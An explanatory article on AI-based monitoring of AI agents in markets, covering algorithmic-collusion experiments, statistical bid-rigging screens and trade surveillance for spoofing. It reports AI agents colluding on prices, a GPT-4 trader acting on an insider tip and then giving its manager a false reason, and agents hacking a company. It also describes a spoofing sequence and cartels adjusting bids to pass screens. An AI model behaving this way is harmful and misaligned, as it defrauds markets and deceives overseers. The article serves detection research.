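# Using AI systems to detect misconduct by other AI systems in markets

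## How AI agents can break market rules, and what a monitor must find

Using AI systems to detect misconduct by other AI systems in markets is a young field that draws on competition economics, securities regulation and AI safety. It covers software that sets prices, bids in auctions or trades securities with little human involvement, and the monitors that watch this software for signs of rule-breaking. A monitor is any automated system that does this and raises alarms, from a statistical test on a year of bids to a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) that reads another program's notes.

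Sellers already commonly delegate pricing to software. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding that in 2015 more than a third of the vendors in a sample of best-selling Amazon products had automated their prices. Most later work builds on the experiment in that paper. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) notes that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have since adopted pricing tools that use generative AI.

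### Agents and offences

Rule-based pricing software follows instructions that a person wrote, for example to match the cheapest rival but never to sell below cost. Its pricing is usually illegal only when its owners have themselves broken the law. *AI and collusion* (2026), a statement by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes a 2016 case in which two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other and then used pricing software to carry out the agreement.

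A reinforcement learner begins without a strategy. It tries different prices, records the profit from each and comes to prefer the more profitable ones. The user of a language-model agent states the goal in ordinary words, so the agent needs neither programmed rules nor a training period in the market. Neves and Bussmann, in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, written at Brazil's competition authority, stress that the user has to specify only an objective, such as maximising profit, and a few constraints.

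These differences affect how an investigator can examine an agent. Investigators can read a written rule directly. A reinforcement learner's strategy is a large set of numbers, which they can run and test but hardly read. A language-model agent leaves a chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, but that text may not give the real reasons for the action.

Three kinds of misconduct concern regulators most. In collusion, competitors hold back from competing to share higher profits, and the prospect of punishment deters each of them from cheating. Collusion is tacit when there is no agreement or communication. Market manipulation is trading or quoting meant to mislead others about supply, demand or price. The standard example is spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them. Insider trading is trading on important information that the public does not have,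 in breach of a duty. These categories can overlap, since simulated AI traders have also learned to coordinate.

### The standard pricing game

Most of the experimental evidence concerns collusion, and most of it comes from one game. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products. In each period both set a price at the same time, and afterwards each sees what the other charged. Seller $i$ then sells the quantity

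$$q_i=\frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}+e^{(a-p_2)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

Economists call this logit demand. $a$ is the quality of the product, $p_i$ is its price, and the last term in the denominator represents customers who buy neither product. The parameter $\mu$ measures how different the products are. When it is small, a slight price cut takes most of the rival's customers. Calvano and colleagues set $a=2$, $a_0=0$, $\mu=0.25$ and a cost of 1 per unit, and later studies have mostly kept these values.

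Each seller's profit per period is $(p_i-1)q_i$. The competitive price, also called the Nash price, is the one at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone. In this game it is about 1.47, and each seller earns about 0.22. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92 and earn about 0.34 on each.

When both sellers charge 1.92, each has a reason to cheat. If one cuts its price to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.92, the cheater earns about 0.41, a gain of 0.07, and its rival's earnings drop to 0.20. But if both then charge 1.47 for a single period, the cheater forgoes 0.11, more than it gained. A short price war is therefore enough to deter cheating, provided that the sellers care about the next period and expect the war to come.

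The collusion index places the outcome on a scale between the two benchmarks:

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar{\pi}-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per seller, $\pi^N$ the profit at the competitive price and $\pi^M$ the profit at the monopoly price. An index of 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits. The benchmarks shift with the number of sellers: with three, Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, give a competitive price of about 1.37 and a monopoly price of about 2.00. It should also be noted that the index measures profit and not price. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, points out that it turns negative when prices fall below the competitive level, but also when they climb so far above the monopoly level that customers leave.

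### Evidence that agents reach high prices

Calvano and colleagues had two copies of a simple reinforcement learner, Q-learning, play this game. Each copy chose among 15 prices and stored both copies' prices from the previous period. It kept a table with an entry for every combination of those two prices and its own next price, 3,375 entries in all. After each period it updated one entry, blending the old value with the profit just earned and the discounted value of the best choice available next. It priced at random early on, then relied increasingly on the table.

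The index was between 0.70 and 0.90 across a wide grid of learning settings. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in response, and in most cases both returned to their old prices after five to seven periods. The response made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the programs had no memory, or gave no weight to the future, profits fell most of the way to the competitive level. Both results suggest that the programs had learned to punish price cuts, rather than simply failing to find the competitive price. The index fell to 0.64 with three sellers and to 0.56 with four.

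It is unclear how far this result applies to real markets. At a mid-range setting, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) write that there is little evidence that firms use Q-learning widely, and that some versions of it show no collusion.

Newer learning algorithms can reach collusion faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) studied one that can choose any price rather than one from a short list. It can reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, which is about five weeks for a seller that reprices every minute but well over a century for one that reprices daily. However, the punishments it learned were not reliable deterrents, making a one-period price cut unprofitable in only 36% of simulations.

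Pricing agents built on language models need no training period. Fish and colleagues gave each seller an agent running on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The agent saw up to 100 past periods of prices and its own sales and profits, and it could leave notes for its next turn. It did not know the demand formula and could communicate only through prices. The researchers tested two instructions, each in 21 runs of 300 periods. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit, but one repeated that aim while the other added that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales.

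Prices ended above the competitive level under both instructions, either of which a merchant could choose in good faith. Under the instruction that mentioned only profit, profits came close to the monopoly level. Under the one that mentioned lower prices, the average price was 1.69 and the index works out to about 0.55.

The agents' notes offer a partial explanation. When Fish and colleagues rewound the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, its next price rose by only 0.039 on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup. The measured retaliation was also small. For each 1.00 change in its rival's previous price, an agent's price moved by about 0.10 under the profit wording and 0.02 under the other wording. Economists still disagree about whether high prices of this kind prove collusion.

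The pattern also appears in other models. In February 2026 the same researchers repeated the test with the profit wording on GPT-5.2, a much more capable system set to reason at length. The average price was 1.79 and the index was about 0.43, lower than GPT-4's near-monopoly result but still far from competitive. Neves and Bussmann found prices above the competitive level with two other models, in English and in Portuguese, under a different demand formula.

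Models differ, however, in how they price. Lee tested four inexpensive models in a market with four sellers, with reasoning off or at its minimum, and ran each combination 20 times for 200 periods. Markets of four Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly, Gemini markets 72% and DeepSeek markets 24%. GPT markets captured none because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled. In mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest prices and pulled others up, yet it earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents that priced just below it. An authority that pursued the seller with the largest gain would therefore often miss the one that led prices up.

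Field evidence is scarcer, and the best of it comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, could not observe which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as the number of price changes a day and the speed of response to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter when at least two such measures changed suddenly within four weeks, and about a fifth of stations qualified. Because adopters may differ from other stations, the researchers used adoption across a station's brand to isolate the software's effect.

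Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the study's researchers, report in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. In markets of two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% where every station had adopted, compared with markets where none had. Assad and colleagues found no increase in such markets when only some stations adopted, and none for stations without a local competitor. This last result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the software merely forecasts demand better, since a local monopolist would profit from better forecasts too. After full adoption, stations also became quicker to match a rival's price cut. However, the researchers inferred the adoption dates and did not observe the software itself, and Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of wrongdoing by any firm.

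### A trader with an inside tip

Evidence on the other offences is thinner. In the best-known experiment, from 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 act as a trader at a simulated firm under pressure to improve its results. A colleague gave it a tip about an unannounced merger. The agent had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, but it often bought the shares anyway and then gave its manager a different reason for the trade, without instructions to do either.

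Apollo researchers later saw the same concealment in Llama 3.3, an openly available model, so it was not unique to GPT-4. Fish and colleagues point to a 2026 simulation by the company Andon Labs in which language models that could communicate with each other used those channels to collude openly. Hall, in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, discusses a real-world attack in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company without any human telling them to. That was not a market offence, but Hall, a securities lawyer, asks how regulators would deal with an agent that did something similar on an exchange.

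### The legal gap

Cartel law mostly requires an agreement. The CMA explains that the UK's main prohibition covers only conduct that amounts to an agreement or a "concerted practice" between businesses. Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own would not violate competition statutes in most jurisdictions, even if prices rise as a result. The rule developed because investigators had to look for communication between firms. Authorities can seldom be certain that high prices come from collusion, and human conspirators keep their pricing rules in their heads.

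People who agree on a price and leave the execution to software are plainly breaking the law, and rivals who pass confidential data through a shared pricing service may be breaking it too. The law is harder to apply when software follows price leaders and punishes price cuts without any contact between firms, or when agents learn to coordinate although nobody intended it. Some authorities can still act in these cases. The CMA, for example, may be able to use a market investigation to remedy coordination without proving that the firms reached any understanding.

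For manipulation and insider trading, the missing element is often intent. Honest dealers cancel orders all day, and a cancelled order is spoofing only if the trader planned from the start to cancel it. Securities lawyers call the guilty state of mind scienter, and Hall asks what could substitute for it if no person is behind the crime. Ghaemi's survey of the research, *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, describes the same problem in competition law, which assumes human intent and explicit agreement. An agent that simply pursues reward may supply neither. Prosecutors do not accept that this excuses the firm. "'The model did it' is not compliance," said Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department in a May 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote.

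The evidence a monitor must find therefore depends on the purpose of its alarm. A suspicious pattern of prices may be enough to open a market investigation. A cartel case needs messages, shared data or some other trace of contact between the firms. A spoofing case needs evidence of purpose, and if the trader is a language model, the only possible sources may be its instructions, its chain of thought and its internal numerical states.

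### Measuring a monitor

Any monitor will miss some guilty cases and flag some innocent ones. Its recall is the share of guilty cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases it flags. Most monitors produce a score, and the user decides how high the score must be to count as an alarm. Raising this threshold lowers both recall and the false-alarm rate.

Researchers often condense this trade-off into one number, the AUROC, which is the chance that the monitor scores a random guilty case above a random innocent one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC is convenient for comparing monitors, but it does not account for how rare guilt is, and guilt may be very rare in markets.

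Suppose that 20 of 1,000 markets are collusive, and that a screen (a statistic or trained classifier that flags suspicious patterns in market data) has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It flags 16 of the 20 collusive markets and misses four. It also flags 98 of the 980 other markets, so only 16 of its 114 alarms, or about 14%, are correct. The screen is still decent, with an AUROC of about 0.93 if the scores of collusive and non-collusive markets follow bell curves of equal width.

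Better recall would hardly help. If the screen caught all 20 cartels with the same false-alarm rate, only 17% of its flags would be correct. Cutting false alarms to 1% while keeping recall at 80% would raise that share to 62%, but this would require a better screen. Making the original screen's threshold strict enough for 1% false alarms would reduce recall to about 42%, so it would flag roughly eight guilty markets and ten innocent ones.

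A monitor can instead treat an alarm as a reason to look again. If a second test of the same accuracy examined the 114 flagged markets, about 13 guilty and 10 innocent ones would remain, and 57% of the remaining alarms would be right. This assumes that the two tests err independently, which may not be true if both use prices. A jump in costs that pushes up every seller's price at once could cause a false alarm in both.

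## The case for statistical screens that find cartels in bids and prices

Screens usually come first in such a sequence of tests because they are cheap and need only market data. Most research on them concerns bid rigging, in which firms that should compete for a contract agree in advance who will win it. In a typical tender, a public authority invites sealed bids for a job such as resurfacing a road, and the lowest bid usually wins. The authority records every bid, including the losing ones, so statisticians have far more data than the winning price alone.

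A competing firm bases its bid on its own costs and its guesses about its rivals, whereas a cartel member bids so that the agreed firm wins. These different motives should leave different patterns in the bids for screens to look for. In *Machine learning with screens for detecting bid-rigging cartels*, Huber and Imhof (2019) stress that their method needs only the data in the official record of a bid opening, so an authority can screen a market without asking the firms for anything or alerting a cartel that might destroy evidence. Older econometric tests need data on each firm's costs, which authorities can rarely obtain in secret.

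This independence from the suspects is even more useful when the bidder is an AI agent. An investigator can compute a screen without obtaining the model, reading its chain of thought or knowing which company built it. Even an agent that hides its reasoning must submit a bid to take part in a tender.

### How cover bids distort a tender

In the four Swiss road-building cartels that Huber and Imhof studied, the members first chose a winner for each contract, considering distance, spare capacity and expertise. They then agreed on the winner's price. The other members submitted cover bids, which were meant to lose while making the tender look competitive.

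Four screens capture most of what cover bids do. Suppose that a tender attracts $n$ bids, ordered from the lowest, $b_1$, to the highest, $b_n$, with mean $\bar{b}$ and standard deviation $s$. Let $s_L$ be the standard deviation of the losing bids alone. Then

$$\text{coefficient of variation}=\frac{s}{\bar{b}},\qquad \text{spread}=\frac{b_n-b_1}{b_1}$$

$$\text{skewness}=\frac{n}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{b_i-\bar{b}}{s}\right)^3,\qquad \text{relative distance}=\frac{b_2-b_1}{s_L}$$

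The first two screens measure how far apart the bids are. Skewness is negative when one bid lies well below the rest and positive when one lies well above. Relative distance compares the winner's lead with the differences among the losing bids. The table shows all four screens for two invented tenders, alongside the averages that Huber and Imhof found in Switzerland for every screen except the spread, which they did not use.

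| Screen | Bids of 100, 104, 109, 115, 122 | Bids of 100, 106, 107, 107.5, 108 | Swiss average, competition | Swiss average, cartel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Spread | 0.22 | 0.08 | – | – |
| Skewness | 0.40 | −1.96 | 0.27 | −0.58 |
| Relative distance | 0.5 | 7.0 | 0.83 | 2.69 |

The second tender looks rigged. A cover bidder doesn't need to work out what the job would cost it. Its bid must be far enough above the winner's that a mistake won't give the contract to the wrong firm, but low enough to be credible. This pushes the losing bids into a narrow band some way above the winning one. The gap between the two lowest bids is weak evidence by itself. In the Swiss data, the second-lowest bid was on average 3.9% above the lowest under a cartel and 4.9% above it under competition. Under the cartel, the losing bids were unusually close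 to each other compared with that gap.

No single screen cleanly separates cartel tenders from competitive ones. The coefficient of variation was as high as 0.14 in one cartel tender and as low as 0.015 in one competitive tender.

### Combining the screens

Machine learning can combine several screens. Huber and Imhof used 584 tenders, 299 from when one of the four cartels was active and 285 from after the cartels had collapsed or an investigation had begun. They trained two models to estimate the probability of collusion from ten measures of a tender. One is the lasso, a regression that discards weak predictors. The other is an ensemble, which averages the predictions of two decision-tree methods and a neural network. The researchers trained both on a random three quarters of the tenders, tested them on the rest and repeated this 100 times.

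Both models classified 84% of the test tenders correctly. The ensemble missed 17% of the rigged tenders and flagged 15% of the honest ones. Raising the alarm threshold from a probability of 0.5 to 0.7 cut the share of honest tenders flagged to about 10%, but raised the share of rigged tenders missed to about 30%.

The result does not depend on one statistic. When Huber and Imhof removed the two most useful screens, accuracy fell only to 83%, because the remaining screens contain much of the same information. When they trained the ensemble on three cartels and tested it on the fourth, it still classified 85% of tenders correctly on average, although it flagged a quarter of the honest ones.

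About half of the tenders in this sample were rigged. Where cartels are rare, most alarms would be false even at the stricter setting, so authorities should act on clusters of alarms. Huber and Imhof suggest that an authority might open an investigation when the model flags more than half of the tenders in a period. If it flags between 20% and 50%, they suggest first checking whether the flagged tenders are concentrated in one region or one group of firms, and whether those firms take turns winning. If false alarms were random, a 10% rate would flag more than half of 20 honest tenders less than once in a million times. But they are unlikely to be fully random, because tenders in one market share the same firms and conditions.

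### Outsiders

The four cartels in that study included every bidder, but many cartels do not, and honest bids from outsiders make the pattern harder to detect. Wallimann, Imhof and Huber (2020), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels*, measured this effect by adding simulated honest bids to tenders that a cartel had rigged in the canton of Ticino. With three outsiders in each tender, an early method that compared two screens with fixed benchmarks recognised only 15% of the rigged tenders.

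Wallimann and colleagues address this problem by computing the screens for every group of three or four bids within a tender and giving the model each screen's mean, median, minimum and maximum across the groups. A tender with eight bids has 56 groups of three and 70 groups of four. If at least three bidders are colluding, at least one group will contain only their bids. On real tenders with outsiders, from two other Swiss cartels, this method classified between 67% and 84% correctly, depending on the sample, compared with 61% to 77% for the earlier screens. Accuracy still fell by 16 or 17 percentage points as the proportion of outside bids grew. Wallimann and colleagues suspect that cartel members bid more competitively when they know outsiders are present.

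Another approach is to judge firms instead of tenders. Imhof and Wallimann (2021), in *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats*, took groups of three firms that had bid together at least three times, discarded all other bids and summarised the screens over the tenders the three shared. Depending on the learning algorithm, they classified 92% to 95% of the groups correctly in Japan, 87% to 91% in Switzerland and 85% to 90% in Italy, where the average of the bids helped to determine the winner. The levels of the screens differed greatly between countries, but collusion moved them in the same direction. They therefore suggest watching for change, such as a halving of the typical spread. Their figures probably somewhat overstate the accuracy an authority would achieve, because each test group consisted either wholly of cartel members or wholly of competitors,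 and an authority would also face many mixed groups.

In *Deep learning for detecting bid rigging*, Huber and Imhof (2021) trained an image-recognition network to detect cartels from plots of bids, without specifying the pattern in advance. They rescaled the bids in each tender so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1, then plotted one firm's bids against those of every other firm in the same tenders. The points spread across the whole plot when firms compete, but a cartel leaves the lower left corner, where two firms both bid low, largely empty. After training on a few hundred of these plots, the network correctly classified about 90% of new ones in Japan and 91% in Switzerland.

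### Moving a model to another market

An authority that has never caught a cartel has no cases to train a model on, so it must use one trained on another country's data, which is less reliable. The image network trained on Japanese plots classified 85% to 86% of Swiss plots correctly, and its errors were mostly false alarms about Swiss firms that were competing. The network trained on Swiss plots classified 79% of Japanese plots correctly, and its errors were mostly missed cartels.

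Huber, Imhof and Ishii (2022), in *Transnational machine learning with screens for flagging bid-rigging cartels*, got better results on a cartel in Okinawa by keeping the Swiss screens but retraining the models on local tenders. The retrained models classified 88% to 97% of the tenders correctly. Wallimann and Sticher (2023), in *On suspicious tracks*, conclude from this work that authorities should be very reluctant to use models trained in other countries.

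Wallimann and Sticher trained models on data from three convicted Swiss cartels, with about 80% accuracy, and ran them on 1,818 Swiss Federal Railways tenders without knowing whether any had been rigged. The models flagged between 2.6% and 10.9% of the tenders, depending on the method and the threshold. A model that misjudges one tender in five could easily flag that many in a market with no cartel, so the flagged tenders are at most candidates for investigation.

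The most ambitious attempt at transfer so far covers 13 markets in seven countries. Imhof, Viklund and Huber (2025), in *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks*, connected similar tenders in a network, so that the evidence from one tender could influence the verdict on another. The strength of the link between tenders $i$ and $j$ depends on

$$e_{ij}=\frac{|C_i\cap C_j|}{|C_i\cup C_j|}\;e^{-(t_i-t_j)^2/\lambda}$$

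where $C_i$ is the set of firms that bid in tender $i$, $t_i$ is its date, and the model learns $\lambda$, which sets how quickly links fade with time. Two tenders held on the same day, with four bidders in common out of six in all, would score 0.67. An odd result in one tender then counts for less if the same firms behaved differently in the tenders around it. *Recurrent losers* (2026) also takes a network approach, to cover bidding in public procurement.

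Imhof and colleagues trained the model on all markets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each market. Average accuracy was 91% for eight Swiss and Okinawan markets. It fell to 84% when they added markets in Brazil, Finland and Sweden, but was still ten percentage points higher than that of an ensemble like the earlier ones. In California, where no court has found collusion, the model classified 94% to 99% of tenders as competitive, which suggests a low false-alarm rate. It performed poorly on a cartel in the US milk market because bid rigging there had hardly changed the distribution of bids, a problem that more training on the same screens cannot solve.

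### Electricity markets

Electricity markets suit screening because firms submit new offers every hour. In Italy, generators first offer power in a day-ahead market, where all successful sellers receive the same price. The grid operator then buys balancing power close to delivery and pays each plant the price it asked. Owners of plants in certain locations can ask too much to be selected in the day-ahead market, creating a shortage that the operator must fill at a higher price in the balancing market.

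*Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Proz and Huber, 2025) studies two such cases. In Campania in 2010, the three owners of four generating units took turns supplying the expensive balancing power on Sundays and holidays, until an anonymous tip exposed them. In Brindisi in 2016, one owner began to withhold power alone and a second joined in. The operator's balancing costs rose by €320 million from the previous year. The two firms apparently had no explicit communication, so the Italian authority pursued them for their individual conduct and not for collusion. The Brindisi case is therefore more like what pricing agents have done in experiments than a road-building cartel is.

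Proz and Huber added four screens for withholding to the usual ones: the number of offers in the day-ahead market, the quantity offered, the number of offers accepted, and the quantity accepted. When they examined only the suspects' balancing offers, the new screens raised accuracy from 61% to 79% in Campania and from 90% to 96% in Brindisi. When they included every plant in the zone and used the subgroup method, the usual screens alone reached 98% or more, and the new ones did not improve on that.

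These high figures should be treated with caution. Proz and Huber warn that their models may fit the peculiarities of two cases, one of which supplied only 37 tenders for the narrower test. The training and test hours also came from the same episodes. The results show that a model trained on part of a cartel's activity can detect more of it, which is easier than detecting a new cartel.

### A screen that needs no known cartels

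All these models learn from labelled examples. Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, take a different route and ask whether the bids make sense for a firm that is competing. They examined about 7,100 auctions held by Japanese cities and 78,000 held by a national ministry. For each bid they calculated

$$\text{margin}=\frac{\text{own bid}-\text{lowest rival bid}}{\text{reserve price}}$$

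where the reserve price is the most that the buyer will pay. The margin is negative for winners and positive for losers. In both sets of auctions, margins close to zero were strangely rare. Firms seldom won or lost by a hair.

Such "missing bids" are suspicious because they mean that a winner could have asked for more at almost no risk. Let $D(b)$ be a firm's chance of winning with a bid of $b$, and let $c$ be its cost. If the firm is competing and prefers $b$ to some higher bid $b'$, then

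$$(b-c)\,D(b)\ \ge\ (b'-c)\,D(b')$$

which rearranges to

$$b\,D(b)-b'D(b')\ \ge\ c\,[D(b)-D(b')]\ \ge\ 0$$

The last step holds because costs are not negative and a higher bid never improves the chance of winning. A bid that is 1% higher must therefore reduce the chance of winning by roughly 1% or more. If hardly any losing bids lie just above the winning ones, raising a bid slightly barely changes that chance, and the condition fails. An analyst can check this without labels, cost data or a theory of what each bidder knew.

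Bids can also be suspicious because a firm would have made more profit by bidding less. In the city of Tsuchiura, where earlier research had found evidence of collusion, a firm that raised its bids by 0.08% while its rivals' bids stayed the same would have won almost as often. If it had instead cut its bids by 2%, its share of wins would have risen from 23% to 66%, and it would have made more profit unless its costs exceeded about 97% of its original bid. High costs could explain why firms did not cut their bids, and low costs could explain why they did not raise them, but the same costs can hardly explain both. Chassang and colleagues estimate with 95% confidence that, if firms earned a markup of at least 2.5%, no more than 40% of the bids were consistent with competition.

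The pattern also fits what happened when Japan's competition authority investigated four groups of firms in the national data. After the investigations began, the gap around zero disappeared in three of the groups. It remained among the suppliers of prestressed concrete, who at first denied the charges and seem to have kept colluding for some time. Rounding does not explain the gap, because the gap is much weaker among low bids and does not appear between the second- and third-lowest bids.

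Failing the test does not prove that a cartel exists. Chassang and colleagues assume that winning one contract does not change a firm's costs on the next, which may not hold, and a firm may also fail because it bids badly. The test is less able to detect collusion when the data include many honest auctions. Across all the auctions, the check for profitable increases detected very little on its own.

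*Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2021) applies similar logic to cartels that take turns winning or favour the previous contractor. Both patterns can arise without collusion, because the firm with the lowest costs may change from job to job or stay the same for years. But a cost advantage should not determine who wins when two bids are nearly equal. If the pattern persists in those close auctions, competition is a poor explanation for it.

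### Which authorities use screens

In March 2026 the CMA stated that it is "actively screening for algorithmic collusion", using machine learning and its own AI agents alongside older tools. It is also using AI to detect bid rigging in public procurement. The CMA treats the results as part of a wider body of evidence, and they do not replace legal and economic analysis. Its statement gives no accuracy figures and mentions no cartel case that began with a screen.

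Wallimann and colleagues, one of whom works for the Swiss Competition Commission, report that the commission opened an investigation in the See-Gaster region in 2013 essentially because of a statistical analysis of bids. In 2016 it imposed sanctions of 5 million francs in a decision covering eight firms, some of which appealed. The case is stronger evidence for screens than any accuracy figure, because nobody had labelled the tenders in advance.

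In 2021 Chassang and colleagues listed Brazil, South Korea, Switzerland, the UK and the United States as countries whose agencies were adopting algorithms to screen procurement bids. The US Department of Justice set up a strike force on procurement collusion in 2019, partly to make more use of data analysis. Electricity regulators also routinely screen bids and prices, according to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026).

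Imhof and colleagues note that authorities must suspect identifiable firms before they can justify a dawn raid. A model that flags particular tenders or groups of firms is therefore more helpful than a test that finds something wrong with a whole market. Screens may also help indirectly by encouraging nervous cartel members to confess in return for leniency.

### Learning from cartels that people ran

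The main objection to machine-learning screens is that their labels come from human cartels that authorities caught. Cartels that escaped may have bid more cleverly, and some of their tenders may be labeled "competitive" in the training data. In their 2019 study, Huber and Imhof tested the effect of such errors by reversing 15% of their labels at random, and accuracy fell from 84% to about 73%. Real errors could do more damage than random ones because they would be concentrated among the cartels that are hardest to detect with screens.

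Some labels also depend partly on earlier screens. In Okinawa, the Japanese authority established collusion only for the most valuable class of contract. Imhof and colleagues also label pre-investigation tenders in three other classes as rigged, partly because an earlier model had classified 90% of them as collusive. High accuracy on such labels partly means that two screening models agree.

AI bidders could depart much further from the training data. Members of the Swiss cartels met as often as once a week, and some set their bids by averaging drafts they had brought. Agents that learn to coordinate don't need meetings, and they don't have to cluster their losing bids. Where sellers post prices instead of bidding, there may be no losing bids to examine. The standard pricing game has only two prices per period, too few to calculate a relative distance. Several studies have found that prices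 vary less over time when a cartel is active, so an analyst could track that variation instead. But costs and demand never change in that game, so competing sellers would also keep their prices steady.

Supporters have two good replies. Collusion shifted the screens in the same direction in 12 of the 13 markets that Imhof and colleagues compared, although the cartels ranged from nationwide schemes to scattered local deals. The missing-bids test depends on the profit motive rather than on human habits, so it should apply to any agent whose task is to maximise profit. But the test assumes that bidders have roughly correct beliefs about their chances of winning, so a learning algorithm that is still experimenting could fail it without colluding. Neither reply addresses collusion that leaves prices looking normal, or cartels that adjust their bids to pass a screen, as Kawai and Nakabayashi found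 that Japanese firms appear to have done.

None of these studies tried its screen on AI bidders, and Idowu and colleagues write that it remains unclear how to adapt the tools used against human cartels to AI. The study of German petrol stations suggests that it is possible to detect from price data when software has taken over pricing, but it did not test a cartel screen. Simulated markets are an inexpensive way to test screens on AI. An experimenter can let learning agents collude, then remove their memory or the weight they give future profit so that they mostly compete, and check whether a screen trained on Swiss road builders can distinguish the collusion from the competition.

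## The case for automated trade surveillance that finds manipulation in orders

Financial exchanges keep far more detailed records than procurement authorities, which have only a handful of bids for each tender. An exchange logs every order, change, cancellation and trade, with the account behind it and the time to a fraction of a second. Trade surveillance is software that searches these logs for signs of market manipulation and insider trading.

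Automated surveillance can look for manipulation in orders because a trader who wants to mislead others about supply or demand has to show them something, usually an order. The exchange logs that order whether or not it trades. This applies to learning agents as well as people. Surveillance can also identify a specific account and sequence of orders.

### From an order to an alert

An exchange matches buyers and sellers through an order book, the list of orders still waiting to trade. Spoofing exploits the order book's display, which usually shows traders how much others want to buy or sell at each price, but not who they are.

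In a hypothetical futures market, orders near the current price total 100 contracts on each side. An agent wants to buy 10 contracts cheaply. It has already placed a buy order for them, which is included in the 100 on the buying side, and it now offers to sell 400 contracts slightly above the current price. Other traders see the large sell order and expect the price to fall, so they accept a lower price and sell to the agent. The agent then cancels the sell order.

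Surveillance software first sorts the exchange's messages by time and rebuilds the order book as it stood at each moment. This step is essential, because a record of trades alone would show only a purchase of 10 contracts. The software can then measure how far the large order tilted the book:

$$\text{imbalance}=\frac{B-A}{B+A}$$

where $B$ is the quantity that traders are offering to buy near the current price and $A$ the quantity they are offering to sell. The imbalance was 0 before the large order and −0.67 after it. The software also calculates features of the sequence itself.

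| Feature | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Relative size | The large order against all other orders on its side | 4 times |
| Cancellation rate | The share of the large order that the agent cancels | 100% |
| Time to cancel | The time between placing and cancelling it | 0.8 seconds |
| Opposite trades | What the agent trades on the other side in the meantime | 10 contracts bought |

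A simple rule raises an alert when all four features pass fixed thresholds. It might require an order at least twice the size of all other orders on its side of the book combined, with at least 90% of it cancelled within two seconds and a trade on the other side between placement and cancellation. The software then ranks the alerts, for example by how often the same account has triggered the rule.

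A human analyst then replays the order book around each alert and looks for an innocent explanation, such as a news report or a position the trader was hedging in another market. The analyst closes the alert or refers it to an enforcement team, which can demand messages, computer code and testimony.

An analyst can learn more from the order of events than from the cancellation itself. Honest dealers also cancel often, but a dealer who quotes prices on both sides of the market and has just bought 10 contracts usually wants to resell them, so it has a reason to keep its offer in place or lower the price. A spoofer withdraws its offer as soon as it has bought. One such sequence may be a change of mind, but forty in a day are much harder to explain and support an inference about intent even if no message records a plan.

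### Learning what manipulation looks like

A fixed rule is easy to explain to a court, and a firm can test its own software against it. But the rule flags a sequence just inside its thresholds and does not flag one just outside, even if the second looks odd as a whole.

A supervised classifier, like those that combine cartel screens, instead learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each feature. It might give a high score to a sequence with a slow cancellation if everything else about the sequence is suspicious. Labels are as much of a problem as they are for cartel screens, because there are few proven spoofing cases. A researcher can insert artificial spoofing into real order data, but the error rate then measures how well the classifier finds that researcher's idea of spoofing.

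Anomaly detectors learn what is normal for an account or a market and flag departures from it, without needing labeled examples. If an account usually cancels 90% of its orders, with a daily standard deviation of three percentage points, then a day at 99% is three standard deviations above normal. The detector could flag a form of manipulation that no one has thought to write a rule for, but it will also flag busy news days and legitimate changes of strategy.

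AI traders could cause an anomaly detector to raise false alarms or miss manipulation. A newly installed agent may look abnormal simply because it is new. If many firms install similar agents, the behaviour they share becomes the baseline for judging each of them.

### How many alerts are false

Regulators and exchanges seldom publish the share of alerts that their analysts dismiss, but where manipulation is rare, that share is likely to be high, as with cartel screens. Suppose that a market produces a million order sequences a day, of which 50 are spoofing, and that a rule flags 90% of the spoofing sequences and only 0.1% of the legitimate ones. It flags 45 spoofing sequences and about 1,000 legitimate ones, so roughly 96% of its alerts are false. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing them would take about 22 full-time analysts. For half of the alerts to be right, the rule could flag only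 about 0.0045% of legitimate sequences.

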